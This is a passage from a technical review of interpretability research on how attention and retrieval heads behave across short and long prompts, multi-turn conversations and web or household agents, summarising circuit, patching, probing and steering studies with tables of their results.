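The opposite mistake is also possible, because circuits that look different can do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task with 21-token prompts. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, and the model has to supply the target next. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

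The circuits differed in structure, and those found with rare tokens were larger. But the connections that seemed specific to one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with new tokens of the same frequency gave a different circuit each time. Makou and colleagues conclude that many connections are interchangeable, so small differences in the input determine which ones the method keeps.

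To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. In these models, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function. They did not examine individual positions or the signals inside a head, so their result doesn't contradict that of Franco and colleagues.

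A comparison of short and long prompts would have to meet the same standard. Besides finding two different circuits, it would have to show that the short-prompt circuit does worse on long prompts than the long-prompt circuit does, and that this gap is larger than the usual gap between two circuits extracted from similar prompts.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* reports a 71% overlap between the text retrieval heads found at 8K tokens and those found at 128K. That is not far below the roughly 80% overlap that Zhang and colleagues found when they changed only the questions. The two studies used different models and scores, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent change with length could be ordinary variation between tests.

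The table shows what each of these studies changed and how long its prompts were.

| Study | What changed | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | One or two short sentences added | About 14 to 24 tokens |
| Sun, addition | Digits in each number | Up to roughly 100 tokens |
| Haklay and colleagues | Whether the method pools positions | One or two sentences |
| Franco and colleagues | Order of names and wording | One or two sentences |
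| Makou and colleagues | How common the tokens are | 21 tokens |

### Looking up one pair among twenty

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) provides the best evidence that a short prompt can hide part of a mechanism. It studies how models look up paired items. For example, a model is given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asked "What does Tim love?" The accepted explanation, which rested mainly on prompts with two or three pairs, was that a model finds the position of the pair the question is about and reads the answer from that position. In this example, it would identify Tim's pair as the fourth and return the fourth food or drink, tea.

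Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered two further possibilities. In a lexical lookup, the model searches for whatever is attached to the word "Tim". In what they call a reflexive lookup, the model follows a pointer to the word "tea" that an earlier step fetched.

All three methods normally give the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers ran a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They took the last token's vector just before the layers that retrieve the answer and inserted it into the run on the first prompt. The model's answer to the first prompt then depends on what the vector encodes.

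| Answer after patching | What the vector carried | Why |
|---|---|---|
| jam | A position | Ann is in the second pair of the second prompt, and the second pair of the first prompt is Joe and jam |
| ale | The word "Ann" | Ann's partner in the first prompt is ale |
| pie | A pointer to "pie" | The second prompt's answer is pie, which also occurs in the first |
| tea | Nothing that affected the choice | The first prompt's answer is unchanged |

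Tests of this kind on nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used lists of up to 20 groups of two or three items. At the beginning and end of a list, the answer mostly followed position. In the middle of a 20-group list, position determined the answer only about 20% of the time. The other answers followed one of the two alternative lookups or came from a group near the one that position indicated, which suggests that the model represented position only approximately.

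The model answered questions about the last item in a group mostly by lexical lookup, and questions about the first item mostly by pointers. This is because the causal mask prevents the vector at "Tim" from containing anything about "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model must find the earlier "tea", pick up a pointer to "Tim" there, and follow it.

Attention-blocking experiments in Gemma 2 2B support this account. When the model needed a pointer, blocking attention from the queried word to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When a lexical lookup was enough, blocking attention from the queried word to every item in the list still left accuracy at 90%.

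Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three methods into one formula for the logit of the item in group *i*:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid p,\sigma_p^2)+w_{\text{lex}}(l)\,[i=l]+w_{\text{ref}}(r)\,[i=r].$$

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive methods point to. A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also raises the logits of neighbouring items. The curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The weights and widths come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

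On one task with 20 groups, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 for agreement with Gemma 2 2B's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation based on position alone, which was developed on prompts with two or three pairs, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

Longer lists also make the prompt longer, so the researchers padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to match the length of the 20-group prompt. The mix of methods still depended mainly on the number of groups. But the 20-group prompt was probably no more than a few hundred tokens long, so the test provides little evidence about much longer inputs.

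A second test, again with Gemma 2 2B, added up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups. Lexical lookup had less influence, and the positional signal became less precise. In the first half of the list, almost no positional information remained for any group except the first. Length can therefore change the mechanism too, even when the added text contains nothing to look up.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these changes could explain why models get lost in the middle. That explanation would also fit the lack of a position effect in Chroma's simple needle test, which has only one relevant needle, so the model can find it without using its place in a list.

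The patching experiments show which of the three methods the model follows when they disagree. They can't rule out that lexical and reflexive lookups also run on short lists, where the positional signal outweighs them. If those lookups do run on short lists, the result supports the view that the same heads work at every length and face more competition in longer prompts. The experiments also replaced the model's entire vector at the last token, so they don't identify the heads involved. The heads that fetch the answer in the next layers would presumably count as retrieval heads, with the position, word or pointer as part of their query.

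### Context-matching heads

The usual test for induction heads also gives each token only one successor, so a head never has to choose among several. In longer, ordinary text, "San" might be followed by "Antonio" in one sentence and "Francisco" in another, and the head has to attend to the right one.

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences built from eight random tokens arranged in four different orders. Each arrangement appears eight times, in shuffled order, for a total of 256 tokens. A token can have a different successor in each arrangement, so the model has to identify which arrangement it is in to predict the next token. A harder version, with patterns made of such arrangements, is 512 tokens long.

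In seven models, including three Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers learned to choose the right successor as the sequence went on. Induction heads in earlier layers attended to all possible successors regardless of context. A test in which every token has only one successor would not distinguish between these two kinds of head.

The adaptive heads depend on what Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads, which attend to one or more of the tokens just before the current one. A probe on the output of such a head can detect whether the current arrangement is the same as the previous one. When the researchers removed one of these heads from layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the prompt, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right arrangement.

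Removing all the context-matching heads sharply reduced the models' accuracy, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it much less. The evidence from natural language is more limited: attention measurements on 32 short prompts, such as one that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco.

Context matching could help a model find the right place in a long document, since a head that also uses the preceding words can exclude most occurrences of a common word such as "a". But context matching can't explain how the model finds a needle before it starts to answer, and Saanum and colleagues didn't test whether the mechanism still works over thousands of tokens.

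### Ablation damage by position

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues measured how the importance of induction heads and function-vector heads changes over the course of a text. Function-vector heads carry information about what task a set of examples demonstrates. Given "hot, cold; big, small; fast", for instance, such a head would help convey that the task is to name opposites.

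To identify function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the task is no longer clear. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples. The more this restores the right answer, the higher the head's score.

Kapl and colleagues trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens. The first, which served as the reference, was a standard 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. The second started with few layers and added more during training by duplicating existing ones. The third passed its input through one block of layers twice. In each model, the researchers mean-ablated the 9% of heads that scored highest as one type, after excluding the top 2% of the other type. They then measured how much worse the model predicted each token in texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

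After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads. The damage from removing function-vector heads then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually became more important in the two unusual models, but not in the standard one. On tasks with worked examples, removing function-vector heads did more damage in all three models.

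So a ranking of heads by importance near the start of a text may not hold a few thousand tokens later. But these results don't show that induction heads matter more when the needed information is far away. A later token has more text before it, so that text is more likely to contain something similar for an induction head to copy. Kapl and colleagues used ordinary documents and did not control where the useful earlier text was. To separate the effect of distance from the effect of having more text to copy from, they would have to keep the predicted token in the same place and move the text it depends on.

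### Why such comparisons are rare

One obstacle is the compute required. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position in a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. Doing the same for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B in a 32,000-token prompt would take about 33 million runs, each processing 32,000 tokens. Finding a position-aware circuit also requires considering pairs of positions, which increase from 120 per head in the short prompt to about 512 million in the long one.

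Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to find their circuits, even though their prompts had only 21 tokens and their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. Their method tests connections one at a time, whereas gradient-based methods need much less compute because, as Sun notes, they can estimate the effect of every connection from about two forward passes and one backward pass. But gradient-based methods weren't accurate enough for the copying task. In models larger than 160 million parameters, circuits from one such method recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for same-size circuits from the slower method.

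Patching also requires matched pairs of prompts. These are easy to make for a needle test, since a researcher can replace one needle with another that has the same number of tokens. But both prompts then contain the same haystack, so comparing them can't show the effect of the haystack's length. To study length, the researcher would have to compare a short prompt with a long one, and their token positions don't line up. Real documents seldom come with a matched version.

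Anthropic's researchers use attribution graphs to map how a model arrives at an answer on a particular prompt. These graphs trace how features (interpretable directions in the model's vectors) influence one another, but they take each head's attention pattern as given. They therefore don't explain why a retrieval head attends to one word rather than to thousands of others, which is the main thing to explain about these heads. For example, a graph could show that a head moved "sandwich" from the needle to the answer, but not why it attended to that word.

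Anthropic published a method in 2025 that addresses this omission. The query and the key are each approximately a sum of contributions from features, so the method can split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position:

$$q_i\cdot k_j\approx\sum_{f}\sum_{g} (W_Q f_i)\cdot(W_K g_j).$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the features' contributions to the vectors at positions *i* and *j*, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. A large term might pair a feature for "the question asks about food" with one for "this word names a food". These terms explain why one token has a high score, but not how that score compares with the scores of the other tokens in a long input.

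ACC++, the method that Franco and colleagues used for their 3,000 prompts, starts from the attention weight. It splits the interaction between queries and keys into separate channels and lists what each earlier component writes into them. It then estimates how much each of these signals contributes to the weight, including its effect on competing tokens. It removes the largest contributors until the weight falls below a threshold, and uses the removed signals as the explanation for the weight.

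ACC++ needs only one forward pass on one prompt, so researchers don't have to find matched pairs. But Franco and colleagues applied it to short prompts, and a 32,000-token input would add tens of thousands of competing tokens to every calculation. The signals it finds can also be hard to interpret. Automatically written descriptions passed a reliability test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

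A trace that follows only the strongest attention links back from the answer would need less storage than one that keeps every attention weight. For a 100,000-token prompt, storing all of Llama 3.1 8B's attention weights would take about 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight, but most of these weights are close to zero. How much the smaller trace would miss depends on the head. One of the heads that Zhou and colleagues measured for RTPurbo attended mostly to a few dozen tokens, which a researcher could examine one by one. Another spread its attention over tens of thousands of tokens, most of which the trace would omit.

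## Evidence from conversations and agents

Language models do much worse when a user gives them a task piece by piece than all at once. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured an average drop of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. In a conversation, much of the text a model reads is its own earlier output, including its mistakes. The same is true of an agent, a system in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, such as clicking a link, and reads the result before choosing the next. The short prompts used to trace circuits contain no such history.

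### Losses across turns

Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing tests and split each one into short pieces. The first piece gives the overall aim. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, then reveals at most one more piece per turn. The model can answer at any turn, and only its best answer counts. For comparison, they also tested the models on the original instruction and on a single message listing all the pieces. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

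| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| API calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Length can't explain most of this. All the tasks needed fewer than 20,000 tokens, and most fit within 8,000. Across all 15 models, putting all the pieces in a single message preserved 95.1% of the original score, so the rewording did little harm. The drop also appeared with only two turns. The researchers split 31 instructions into different numbers of pieces and ran GPT-4o on each version several times. With more turns, the model could still do the tasks, but far less reliably. Its 10th-percentile score fell from 81 with one turn to 38 with two and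 19 with eight, while its 90th-percentile score never fell below 87.

Putting everything in one message removes both the division into turns and the model's own earlier replies. Another experiment helps separate the effects of these two changes. After giving the last piece, the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listed all the pieces again. Scores improved but stayed below those for a single message. The remaining loss can't come from a failure to retrieve distant text, because every requirement was now right before the answer. The old replies were still in the context, and they may interfere with the model's use of the requirements, as distractors do in a long document.

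Two other findings fit this explanation. On the maths and Python tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since some problems may lead to both early answers and errors. On four tasks, the last answers in a conversation were 20% to 300% longer than single-message answers, which suggests that the models kept adding to earlier attempts.

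The newest models in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the loss may be smaller today. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) extends the approach to users who change their minds during the conversation. Laban and colleagues scored only the answers, so their results don't show what any attention head did.

### Attention to earlier instructions

Chatbots may drift from their instructions because their attention to them fades as a conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of chatbots with different instructions talk to each other. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, and the researchers attributed this partly to attention decay.

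A model can fail to follow an instruction that it can still repeat. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions word for word in 61% of cases, with an average BLEU score of 0.82, where 1 is an exact match. Models still often failed to follow such instructions, and the paper's attention maps show that attention was concentrated on the latest one. A request to repeat an instruction gives the attention heads something to match, but an unrelated request may not. Good recall therefore shows only that the heads can retrieve the instruction, and they may still not attend to it when it applies.

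*When Attention Closes*, a May 2026 paper by Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues, summarised by the website ScienceToStartup (2026), tests what happens when a model can no longer attend to its instructions. The researchers measured how much attention newly written tokens give to the tokens that define the task. This attention should decline somewhat because every turn adds tokens. To find out whether the loss matters, they imposed a sliding window that put the instructions out of reach at a predictable turn. With a window of 4,000 tokens and 200 tokens per turn, this would happen after about 20 turns.

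In Mistral, blocking attention this way cut recall of 20 facts from nearly perfect to 11%. It also made the model violate its assigned persona more often than user pressure did. Both effects began at the predicted turn. Some other models kept following their instructions with almost no attention to them, while others failed even though a probe could still detect information about the goal in the residual stream.

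Since only attention moves information between tokens, heads must have moved this information from tokens still inside the window. Those tokens may have received it from the instructions earlier, or they may belong to replies that show the persona in use. A circuit traced on a short prompt might run directly from the instruction to the answer and omit these intermediate tokens. But the window restricted every head, so the experiment doesn't show which heads carry the information.

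The probes predicted whether a model would recall correctly in a given episode with an AUC of up to 0.99. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance. A probe can predict failure this well without recovering the missing fact, so *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tests for the fact itself. When Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong value, a probe on the final layer identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Restating the correct pairing near the question restored performance. So in many of these errors, the model had the right value available but wrote a different one. This is stronger evidence than Lu and colleagues' "know but don't tell" result, in which the probe recovered only the answer's location.

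Fading attention is not the whole explanation either. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes drift over many turns as an equilibrium that developers can control, rather than inevitable decay. *Beyond the Attention Stability Boundary* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports the opposite failure, in which accumulated earlier context outweighs a new instruction given partway through a task. If attention simply faded with age, the model should follow the newer instruction.

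### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to trace the cause of one specific error in a working agent. Qwen2.5-7B carried out tasks on live websites, with up to ten steps per task. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of available actions. Its prompt contained that list, the task, a simplified version of the page and at most the last three steps.

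In 300 runs, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions named a page element that was not on the list. When the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax's site, for instance, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list instead of taking a valid step such as clicking "Shop". The researchers converted the vectors at intermediate layers into word predictions and found that, before such errors, the predictions from later layers settled on words like "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The model seemed to produce a plausible strategy without first testing it against what the page allowed.

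They then looked for the components responsible. Amplifying one feed-forward layer tenfold could turn a valid action into an invalid one, but the result was often a garbled identifier, unlike the agent's natural errors. Adding noise to individual heads usually had little effect. Changing several components together repaired few errors, as the table shows. The last two rows show steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's vectors.

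| Intervention | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the output of all heads in layer 22, halve feed-forward layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Triple the ten heads with the largest measured effects, halve feed-forward layers 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Steer along a probe direction | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steer along the same direction, with the action list in another format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

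Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is distributed over many components. The 8.9% figure is the best of dozens of combinations, so it is evidence against a simple repair. But tripling a head's output amplifies whatever the head attends to, which makes the error worse if that is the wrong entry. Aghzal and colleagues also didn't select heads by retrieval score. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether retrieval heads contribute to these errors.

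Activation patching showed that the action list contributed to the error. In cases where the agent wrote "Search", adding noise to the list lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67. Restoring the original vector in the last layer raised the probability by 0.36, but an increase is almost guaranteed there because the model computes its next word directly from that vector. Restoring only one layer's attention output raised the probability by at most 0.075.

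### One answer in two places

When the agent acts correctly, it retrieves the identifier of a page element by copying it from its prompt. Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the action list during valid steps to test whether the agent's choice depended on the list. The choice changed only when the list was the sole source of the identifier. In half of the valid steps, the agent could recover the identifier from its action history because it had already used it, and the noise did not change its choice.

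Repeated information in an agent's context can make a circuit found on a single prompt seem unnecessary, even though it was correct for that prompt. At the first step of a run, the history is empty, so a circuit traced there would lead from the action list to the answer. A few steps later, the same identifier may appear in both the list and the history. Disabling the path from the list would then not hurt the model's performance, even if that path still worked as before.

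Tracing a new circuit at the later step may not help. Suppose the agent gives the right identifier a probability of 90% when the list or the history is intact, and 10% when both are corrupted. Corrupting only one leaves the probability at 90%, so testing one source at a time would make both look irrelevant. Averaging over steps would also mislead. If corrupting the list lowers the probability by 80 percentage points in half of the steps and has no effect in the other half, the average drop is 40 points, which is wrong for every step.

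The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause a similar problem, though that redundancy is in the model rather than the text. Here, one set of retrieval heads could read the identifier from either the list or the history. If so, the heads involved would stay the same throughout the run, but a circuit that also specified where they read would not remain correct. Blocking the heads' attention to the list, to the history and then to both would test this, but Aghzal and colleagues did not run that experiment.

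Researchers tried to construct matched prompts by removing the valid action that the agent had chosen. The agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the altered run as in the original only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages. A researcher can avoid this divergence by saving the prompt from one step and editing it without letting the agent continue, but the result then applies only to that step.

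### Predicting and steering errors

The probe used for the successful steering reads the residual stream. Trained on the vector at the end of the prompt, it predicted whether the next action would be invalid with an AUC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. The signal was stronger once the model began writing the identifier field. Steering at that point gave the best result, fixing 85% of errors, compared with at most 41.5% at the end of the prompt.

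If these rates held for all the agent's steps, the share of invalid actions would fall from about 33% to about 9%. But an action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task. The percentages also imply a test on just 41 errors, and 85% was the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. Changing the action list from JSON to a numbered list lowered the figure to 58%, so the direction partly reflects the prompt's format. Correcting the output with this direction also doesn't show which heads failed to read the list.

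*Goal-Drift Probes*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports much better predictions for longer failures. Its agent, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, alternates written reasoning with actions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A linear probe predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC stayed at 0.939 or higher after the researchers linearly removed information about the number of steps taken, so the probe was not relying only on step count. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on separately collected runs. The method also worked on Llama 3 8B.

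An agent may fail with its goal intact because it can't find an object or keeps repeating an action, so predicting failure is not the same as detecting a forgotten goal. The probes could also identify which task the agent was doing, with 83.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each task). The different kinds of failure had similar directions in the residual stream, which suggests that the probe detects a general sign of trouble. The probe doesn't show whether a retrieval head missed something in the history.

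### Representations that change during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction's meaning can change as the context grows, contrary to an assumption behind both probes and steering. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes/no questions. Such a probe may instead track the answer the model is likely to give, whether or not it is true, so they included training prompts that declare an "opposite day", on which the model should give wrong answers.

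They then replayed conversations written in advance and measured how well the probe separated right from wrong answers. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, and $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$ are the right and wrong answers, the measure is

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q}\left[\phi(q,a^{+})-\phi(q,a^{-})\right].$$

Each question adds to the margin the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, so scores of 3 and −2 add 5. In one conversation, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and came to call itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, which means the probe now gave the wrong answers higher factuality scores. The model's own accuracy changed similarly.

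| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

Content also matters more than length in this case. Science-fiction stories, including one written in response to a request for ten pages, changed the representations much less. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the representations switched each time it changed roles. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing rather than reflect a lasting change in what it knows. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

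A conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. With no conversation, pushing the model along one direction made it answer "yes" more often. The same push made it answer "no" more often after the chakras conversation, but still made it answer "yes" more often after the consciousness conversation. Aghzal and colleagues' steering direction could similarly work at one stage of a run and fail at another.

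These results matter for retrieval heads because a head computes its queries and keys from the same residual stream. If the vectors change during a conversation, a head might attend to different tokens even though its weights do not change. Heads must also have carried the conversation's influence to the answer, but Lampinen and colleagues did not trace them, so it is unknown whether retrieval heads were among them.

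### Retrieval heads in an agent's history

No published study appears to have measured or masked retrieval heads late in an agent's run. The closest is *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026), which puts records of past runs in the agent's prompt. These records normally improve performance, but masking the ten heads with the highest retrieval scores in Qwen2.5-7B, or the top five in Llama 3.1 8B, removed much of the improvement. Masking the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

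Five heads are about 0.5% of Llama's total, so a very small group seems to do much of the retrieval from these records. But the researchers masked heads only in agents that had the records in the prompt. Some of the loss may come from the agent reading its task or current surroundings less well. Masking the same heads in an agent without the records would show how much of the loss comes from this.

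Records of past runs resemble a document added to a prompt, while the history of a live run contains old versions of the current page, abandoned plans and failed actions, many of which look like the information the agent needs now. A retrieval head that copied an identifier from an old version of the page would be doing what it does in a needle test, but the agent's next action could be invalid. To test whether retrieval heads become more important as a run continues, a researcher could save prompts from early and late in the same run, make sure the needed result appears only once in each, and mask the same heads in both.

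A longer history can help an agent as well as distract it. *Read More, Think More* (2026) gave web agents their observations from the past zero, four or nine steps and found that history improved most models' success rates. History also tended to reduce how often agents repeated their previous action. To avoid repeating an action, an agent has to read it and then write something else. The retrieval score counts only tokens that a head attends to as the model copies them, so it would miss a head that helps in this way.
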